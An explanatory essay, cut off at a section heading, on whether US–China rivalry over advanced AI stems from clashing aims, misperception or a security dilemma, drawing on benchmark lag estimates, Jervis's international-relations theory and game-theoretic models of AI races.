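# Is US–China Rivalry over Advanced AI a Real Conflict of Interest or a Product of Perceived Racing?

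## How AI became a contest between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and for about a decade both governments have treated it as a source of economic and military strength. American companies build the most capable systems, and Chinese companies are some months behind, with far fewer advanced chips. Since 2022 Washington has restricted sales of these chips to China, while Beijing has backed efforts to make its own. American officials often describe the competition as a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast discussion, opens with clips of cabinet members, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who warns that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

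Observers disagree about why the United States and China compete over AI. Some think the two states want things they cannot both have. Others think at least one government is wrong about what the other is doing. Another possibility is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which neither state wants to attack or dominate the other, but each step one takes to make itself safer leaves the other less safe, so both compete anyway.

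The answer matters because the remedies differ. If the two governments' aims really conflict, more talk will not resolve the conflict, and they must bargain over terms or rely on deterrence, which means convincing the other side that aggression would do it more harm than good. If one government is acting on a false belief, better information could easily end much of the competition. In a security dilemma, each side may understand the other fairly well and still be afraid to stop, so it needs reassurance and a way to verify that the other is keeping to a limit. The wrong remedy can do harm, because reassuring a state that does want dominance gives it time to pursue it, and threatening a frightened state makes it more afraid.

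### The vocabulary

Much of the argument concerns AI that companies are still trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Neither has an agreed test. In the Brookings discussion, R. David Edelman, a former cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, said that no memo will arrive on the day someone reaches AGI, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Without an agreed test, it is hard to support a claim that one country is about to win a race to AGI.

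Frontier models are the most advanced AI systems of their time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers, and outsiders need them to run the model themselves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American frontier models are closed. Publication is hard to undo, and people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, noted in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

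The United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, apply in this contest chiefly to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

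### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

The investor Kai-Fu Lee dates China's "artificial intelligence fever" to March 2016, when a Google program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol before more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a paper from Donald Trump's first term, starts its history of the rivalry with that match.

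- July 2017: China published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight model that seemed to rival the best American ones.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race* and in it, as CAISI recounts, ordered evaluations of Chinese frontier models.
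- August 2025: China's State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, research and public services.
- 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping held two summits, and after the second, in September, their governments announced a dialogue on AI.

People interpret the same events differently. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, said of the 2017 plan that if China announces it will do whatever it takes to surpass the United States, Americans will respond. She took the plan as evidence of what China wants. The Brookings paper treated it as more ambition than achievement, and therefore as weak evidence of what China could do. Similarly, an American official can defend the chip controls as protection against a stronger Chinese military, while a Chinese official can see them as an attempt to hold the country down. Either mutual fear or opposed aims could lead two states to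 act this way, so the order of events alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most measurements from 2026 put Chinese models between three and eight months behind American ones. Researchers usually estimate the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding how long ago the best American model scored the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model then available and counts back to the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

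Epoch's country comparison stops at the end of 2025, and evidence for later dates comes from a mix of sources. CAISI runs its own tests, some of them on unpublished problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated the lag on cyber tasks, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry has also estimated it for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, which only approximates a US–China comparison. In the newest of these, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

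| Source | What it compares | Date of data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, broad index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine tests in five fields | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models, overall ability | July 2026 | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025) |
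| NDTV, from UK AISI | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, cyber tasks only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models of any country, broad index | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks only | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
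| Raschka | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers can tune models to the questions, deliberately or by accident. Difficulty also matters. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public set of school mathematics problems, with 98.6% against 99.5%, but scored only 41.7% against 80.1% on an unpublished test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language.

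Gaps stated in per cent need the same caution. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that on 5 October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year. His figure is based on one leaderboard, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A small difference in score can mean a short or a long lead in time, depending on how fast scores at that level are rising.

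The size of the gap is more certain than whether it is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, while CAISI saw the gap widen in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. DeepSeek also had an interest in the result, and its technical report rated V4 Pro about equal to much newer American models than CAISI did. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected a lag of up to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips abroad and American companies had made distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder. The same article gave measured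 index scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, though the index had recently changed its method in a way that put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

Public opinion has swung more widely than any of this. After DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Yet R1 scores about 139 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale, scores about 143. The same thing happened in July 2026 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reported that it had beaten the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a web page. Within a week, British and American officials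 published a joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Both results can be correct, since building a web page and breaking into a network are different skills, but the headline's claim that China had erased America's lead was wrong.

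Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that policymakers do not base their decisions on estimates of the US lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from their policies that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, reasoned similarly about a lead of six to nine months, saying that "every month counts". If Qian is right, a more accurate estimate would calm few people, because they fear what China might do next. That fear could still be well founded, since a rival six months behind is close and the benchmarks cover only models that companies have released or let others test.

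### The pace of progress

A lag measured in months matters more when the technology is improving quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. The rise has been linear, so on this measure progress sped up and then continued at a steady rate.

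If scores rise by 14 points a year, a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points, compared with three and a half if they rise by 6 points a year. China can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows if progress speeds up, and an American who stresses the growing gap need not dispute that the lag in months is steady. The conversion is rough because scores jump when companies release new models, so the size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in points or time. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The trend line would imply a delay of seven months, but Epoch AI gives the average as four.

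### Rivalry and war

Explanations of why the two countries compete are often mistaken for explanations of whether they will fight. Rivalry is sustained competition for advantage, through subsidies, export controls, espionage or the military use of AI, while war is armed conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims for four decades and never fought each other openly. Proving that Washington and Beijing want incompatible things would therefore explain their rivalry, but not why they would go to war instead of reaching a settlement that let both avoid the losses of war.

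If China is not trying to reach AGI first, talk of a race is largely mistaken, but a war could still start for other reasons. The Brookings paper imagined a confrontation in the South China Sea in which AI-enabled weapons escalate the fighting faster than commanders can control it, even though neither government intended to go that far. An ocean separates the two countries and neither claims the other's land, which removes one common motive for invasion. But that has little bearing on why they compete over chips, and a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead might still consider force.

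## Three explanations of rivalry and how to tell them apart

Two states have a conflict of interest when one can get what it wants, correctly understood, only at the other's expense. For example, if the United States wants to remain the strongest military power in East Asia and China wants to take its place, at most one can succeed, however well they understand each other. But a government can be wrong about what it needs, and a quarrel over something neither side needs is not a conflict of interest in this sense.

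A misperception is a false belief about the other side's aims, abilities or actions. An American president would misperceive China's actions if he or she believed that China had a secret crash programme to build AGI when it had none. A Chinese leader would misperceive American aims if he or she believed that Washington designed its chip controls to bring down the Communist Party when it had a narrower military purpose.

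A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safe make another less safe, even if their aims don't clash and neither holds a false belief. As the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), people can usually protect themselves at home without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows. States often can't. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but Japan still had to worry about what the British navy could do.

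### The case that the usual question leaves out

Whether two states' aims clash and whether their governments see each other correctly are separate questions, but people usually conflate them by asking whether a rivalry is a real conflict or a misunderstanding.

| | Both governments see correctly | At least one government is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Their aims clash | Conflict of interest | Conflict of interest that error hides or worsens |
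| Their aims are compatible | Security dilemma | Misperception |

Rivalry can arise without either a conflict of interest or a misunderstanding. Two states with compatible aims may still compete because governments can rarely be sure what others will do. Suppose Beijing wants only to be safe, and Washington, after weighing the evidence sensibly, puts the chance of that at 60%. Washington has made no mistake, but it may still decide that a 40% risk is too high. Once both have started to race, each correctly expects the other to continue.

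The political scientist Charles Glaser developed this point in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Jervis had described a "spiral model", in which two states that seek only security provoke each other into increasing competition. Glaser argued that the security dilemma gives the spiral a rational foundation, so it can start even if neither state misreads the other.

Misreading makes it worse. Jervis described how leaders fail to see that their own arms alarm others, and so fail to see that others may be arming out of fear. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation that felt targeted should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt, even though the Soviets could have objected simply out of fear of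 attack.

Jervis found another example in a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would follow if Britain alone, Russia alone, or both built a line, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not consider the case in which neither built. He also called Britain's gain from a railway defensive and Russia's offensive. The popular argument for racing to AGI is similar. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sums it up: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. People who argue this way do mention mutual restraint, but mostly to say that they would like it but can't get it.

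A false belief can also hide a conflict. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War. Jervis thought their policy was disastrous, though it would have been well designed for a Germany that wanted only security.

Neither the amount of competition nor the order of events can show which explanation is right. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis argued that realists and neoliberals disagreed about whether conflict is unnecessary, given that states seek security, although they seemed to disagree about how much conflict there is. For AI, too, the question is whether both countries could have been just as safe without their chip controls and subsidies.

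### Two types of state

Much depends on whether the rival is a security-seeking or a revisionist state. A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would accept mutual restraint if it could trust the restraint to hold. A revisionist state wants more than security, such as territory or dominance, and would compete even if it felt safe. Jervis drew a similar distinction between status-quo powers and aggressors, and Glaser calls states with motives beyond security "greedy".

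The two types can be hard to tell apart by their behaviour. Jervis thought the difficulty depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. When defence is easier and the weapons look different, a security-seeking state can buy only defensive weapons, and other states can see that it has. When attack is easier, even a state that wants only security may have to act like an aggressor.

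AI looks like a bad case on both counts, though the evidence is thin. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender fix them or an attacker use them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise. The paper cites analysts who warn that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's nuclear submarines. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

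The types are also harder to tell apart when a state defines security broadly. In 1930 a French spokesman said that his country's security included the world's respect for it, its economic interests, and everything else that made up its grandeur. Jervis remarked that security in this sense is almost automatically competitive. A government that feels safe only while it leads the world in AI may sincerely want only safety, but two governments cannot both have that kind of safety, so their search for security becomes a conflict of interest.

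Jervis later took up the question in a 2001 article, "Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?" He found elements of a deep security dilemma, but he thought the root of the conflict was a clash between two social systems with opposed ideas of how to order the world. Given that clash, both sides could hardly have been secure at the same time, and the Cold War could not truly end until Soviet foreign policy changed fundamentally. This conclusion surprised people who knew his work. The historian Francis Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he read the article three or four times and then asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

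The article is a good model for studying the rivalry over AI because Jervis showed that both sides were afraid and also asked whether both would have been content if they had been safe. In *Psychology and Security*, he wrote that his answer had changed over the years, and he wondered whether loyalty to the Democrats had shaped his early views on foreign policy. Military opinion also changed. By the 1970s, according to a survey he cited in 1978, 36% of American officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Decades of evidence left this much doubt, so we should not expect to classify the rivalry over AI quickly.

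### Three games

Simple games make the differences between the three explanations exact. Suppose two states each choose to race or to restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how much a state values each combination of its own choice and the other's, and they are the same for both states.

| Result for a state | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
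| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both restrain | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In deadlock, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 2 if the other restrains itself, and 3 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race, and neither would gain from a treaty to slow down, because both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Two governments would be in deadlock if each valued fast AI progress for its own sake more than it feared the other's progress.

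The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who keep to their posts catch a stag and share it, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, just as both states here like mutual restraint best. Neither state has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back, but if it expects the other to race, racing is the better choice because it yields 2 instead of 0.

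The stag hunt is the closest of the three games to a security dilemma. Jervis pointed out that cooperation is harder for real states than for the hunters. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit deprives the others of the stag but does not threaten them, whereas a state that arms threatens its rivals. Leaders who want restraint also cannot bind their successors to it.

The stag hunt shows exactly how much trust restraint requires. Let p be the probability that the other state restrains. The expected values are then:

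- Restrain: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A state that is 60% confident that the other will show restraint expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If both states are 60% confident, both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had shown restraint.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the required probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and if it were worth −2, the probability would rise to 4/5. When Americans argued about whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People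 can disagree this way even if they agree about what the other side wants.

The prisoner's dilemma here differs from the stag hunt only in that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing now gives 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Restraint gives 4p, which is at least 2 + 3p only if p is at least 2, and no probability can exceed 1. In a single play, even a state that was certain of the other's restraint would race, to get 5 instead of 4. Both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so both would gain from an enforceable treaty, unlike states in deadlock.

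### How a belief about the prize can create a conflict of interest

If racing alone is worth v, a state does best to restrain itself only if it thinks the other will do the same with a probability of at least 2/(6 − v). That threshold is 2/3 when v is 3, 4/5 when v is 3.5, and certainty when v is 4. Above 4, no probability is high enough, so more trust would not lead either state to restrain itself.

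Two governments that want only to be safe can move from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma without becoming more aggressive. This can happen because their leaders come to believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. If the leaders are right, their countries' interests now really do conflict. If they are wrong, they are misperceiving what winning would bring, but they will act as if their interests conflicted until they find out.

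Both states can end up racing even if only one of them wants to win. Suppose that one state values racing alone at 5 and the other values it at 3. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this and races too, since it gets 2 if it races and 0 if it holds back. It has made no mistake and would have preferred mutual restraint, but an outsider who looked only at its conduct could not tell it from a state that wanted to win. So evidence that both countries are racing does not show that both want to win.

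### Enmity, skill and information

In these games, a single number represents everything a state gains by racing when the other does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much competitors dislike each other's success separately from how capable they are and what they know.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success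 as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but how little safety a team chooses matters more when µ is small.

Start with n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. Against this, it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases the lower safety costs it ε. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams they give these risks:

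| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

Lower enmity and a larger role for skill both reduce the risk whenever it is above zero. Adding teams usually raises it. When enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) are both 1 and teams have no information about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

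The risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If enmity is half as great, it chooses 0.5.

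Information about progress and information about aims can therefore have opposite effects on the United States and China. If Washington learned that China was closer behind than it had thought, it might take more risks. If it learned that China would use a lead less harmfully than it had feared, its enmity would fall and it could be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build trust, so a government may have to choose between secrecy and trust.

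The model contains no evidence about real states. Every team in it has the same level of enmity, and the results don't depend on whether that enmity comes from clashing aims, fear or a mistake. The model can therefore show how enmity affects the risk, but not which explanation is correct.

### When is the race to AGI a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, took up this question in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They object that Armstrong and colleagues do not explain why the players invest in the race at all, and their own model centres on the prize. Despite the title, they find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under a certain condition.

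Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which covers dangers such as losing control of AGI, its misuse to make weapons, or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

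(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the gain a country expects from accelerating while the other does not, before counting the danger. If c is larger than this gain, the result is what the paper calls a coordination game, in which the countries rank the outcomes in the same order as players in a stag hunt.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the expected gain from accelerating is 2. The size of the danger then decides the game:

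| Result for a country | Danger c = 1 | Danger c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

With a danger of 1, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. With a danger of 3, it should keep to the baseline if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 probability that the other will too. With these payoffs, the required probability is the expected gain from accelerating divided by the danger, c. If that ratio is above 1, a country accelerates even when it is certain the other will keep to the baseline.

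The two models agree more than their presentation suggests. The gap between A and B plays the same role as enmity, since both measure how much a country prefers its own success to its rival's. A country can therefore become more careful either because it fears AGI more or because it cares less about losing.

Countries invest year after year, so the RAND paper also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. If they choose one pace and stick to it, restraint holds when

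((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is a country's return in a round when both keep to the baseline and F is its return when it accelerates alone. Take the example with a danger of 1, so that accelerating has a net gain of 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by more than 0.11. If the chance is 50%, it must exceed F by more than 1. Expecting AGI soon therefore makes restraint harder.

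C does not obviously exceed F, since a country that speeds up alone may well earn more in the meantime. The countries can still sustain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat is enough if each country earns more under mutual restraint than in a race. But a country can carry out the threat only if it can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

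They list many limits to their model. It has only two players, equal payoffs and no benefit from following a leader. More seriously for explaining the rivalry, it assumes that both countries assess the prize and the danger in the same way, which rules out misperception.

Other papers assume different payoffs and so model the rivalry as different games. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. In RAND's terms, they think c is very large. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to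 Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Nobody can yet measure the prize or the danger of a technology that does not exist, so the choice between the games still depends on judgement.

A greater danger does not always make cooperation easier, either. In the RAND model, the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that the cost is 1 if one does and 4 if both do, with the other numbers unchanged. Accelerating alone is still worth 7 and mutual restraint 6, but mutual acceleration is now worth only 2, less than the 3 a country gets by keeping to the baseline while the other accelerates. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down. Jervis notes that each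 then tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so two governments that dread a race may still accelerate in the hope that fear will make the other back down.

### Why opposed interests are not enough for war

Even states in deadlock have good reason not to fight. The standard argument, which Fearon gave in 1995, is that war is destructive, so both sides would usually do better to agree beforehand on a settlement that reflects its likely result.

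Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. The stronger state expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the weaker expects 40 − 10 = 30, so any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The width of that range, 20, is the combined cost of the war. If the states cared more about the prize, the costs would be smaller relative to it and the range would shrink, but some range would remain as long as war cost them anything. This assumes that the states can divide what they are fighting over or compensate each other for it.

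To explain a war, then, we have to explain why the two sides missed the bargain. They may disagree about who would win. If the stronger state puts its chances at 80%, it will not accept less than 70. If the weaker one puts its own chances at 60%, it will not give up more than 50, and no deal satisfies both. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so talking may not fix the problem. AI could make these disagreements more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and assess, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computer systems. A bargain can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

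### What each explanation predicts

A rival's response to reassurance, information or concessions from the other side can distinguish the explanations. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which an ambitious state sees concessions as weakness and asks for more.

| Explanation | Reassurance | Better information | Concessions |
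|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest (deadlock) | Changes little, because fear is not the cause | Makes the clash plainer, though it may help the two agree on terms | The rival accepts them and goes on competing, unless it must give something in return |
| Conflict of interest (prisoner's dilemma) | Fails by itself, because racing against a trusted rival pays best | Helps if it exposes cheating | Work only as part of a deal with checks and penalties |
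| Security dilemma | Works if it raises trust far enough | Helps if it concerns aims or compliance; news of the rival's progress may do harm | The rival tends to answer in kind, especially if they make it less vulnerable |
| Misperception | Works if it corrects the false belief | Removes much of the competition | Often unnecessary |

A false belief about the size of the prize belongs in the last row, even though it makes states act as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, information that convinced both governments the prize was smaller than they thought could ease the rivalry more than any promise.

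In a security dilemma, reassurance works best when it changes what a state can do as well as what it says. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened sites, because it would then have less reason to fear a first strike. The United States would give up some ability to harm the Soviet Union in return for a calmer rival. Jervis also recommended inspections and dividing large agreements into small steps, so that a state loses little if the other cheats and can then stop cooperating.

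How a rival responds is still hard to interpret. A security-seeking state may refuse a sincere offer because its trust is below the threshold for cooperation. It may also accept a concession and press for more because the other side seems to have no choice but to cooperate. A revisionist state can keep to a few agreements that barely constrain it while it waits for a better chance. Small steps therefore reveal little about a rival's aims until they limit something that a state bent on dominance would not give up, such as the size of its largest training runs.

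## What each government wants and where the aims clash

People who think the United States and China want incompatible things usually rely on four claims:

1. Great powers try to dominate their own region and to stop any rival from dominating another.
2. China wants to displace the United States as the leading power, first in Asia and then worldwide.
3. The two political systems threaten each other, so neither government can feel safe while the other thrives.
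4. The country that leads in AI will spread its values and may be able to impose them.

Regional ambition, Chinese strategy and ideology would each be reason enough to expect a clash, so a critic who refutes one of these arguments still has to answer the others. Only the argument about ideology makes AI the main object of the rivalry rather than one of many fields in which the two countries compete.

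### Regional dominance

In the best-known argument about regional power, the political scientist John Mearsheimer says a state is safest when it is by far the strongest in its own region and no other state dominates another region. He reasons that no world government protects states from one another, every great power can harm others, and no state can be sure what another will want in twenty years. The United States became dominant in the Americas, and in the twentieth century it helped stop Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union from doing the same in Europe or Asia. Mearsheimer expects China to try to push the United States out of Asia, and the United States to resist.

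In this theory, both states at first want only to survive, as in a security dilemma. Their interests come to conflict because China seeks to dominate Asia and the United States seeks to prevent it. The theory could be true even if Chinese leaders sincerely want peace, so a better test is whether a state's aims grow with its power.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) argue in *What Does China Want?* that China's aims have not expanded as its economy has grown. They write in the introduction, reprinted in the newsletter Pekingnology, that the economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, yet nearly all the issues China cares about today go back at least to the nineteenth century. Denny Roy, a senior fellow at the East-West Center, replied in Asia Times that China had little need for new claims because its old ones were already vast, and that it now enforces them more aggressively.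 One contributor to *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of letters about the article, adds that Beijing takes more risks as its capabilities grow, even if its goals have stayed the same.

A state that pursues its old aims harder is more dangerous to its neighbours, but it does not necessarily want to dominate them. Roy thinks China does want to dominate its neighbours, and he expects it to seek a veto over their policies through military and economic pressure, without conquering them. Such a veto would be the kind of regional dominance Mearsheimer predicts, though one limited to a few sensitive subjects would fall well short.

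The American aim is easier to document. In his opening statement to the 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump calls it a national security imperative to maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. If one state insists on dominance and the other refuses to accept it, their aims conflict even if the second does not want to dominate anyone. Evidence that China's aims are limited is therefore not enough to show that the two countries' aims are compatible.

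### What Chinese texts can show

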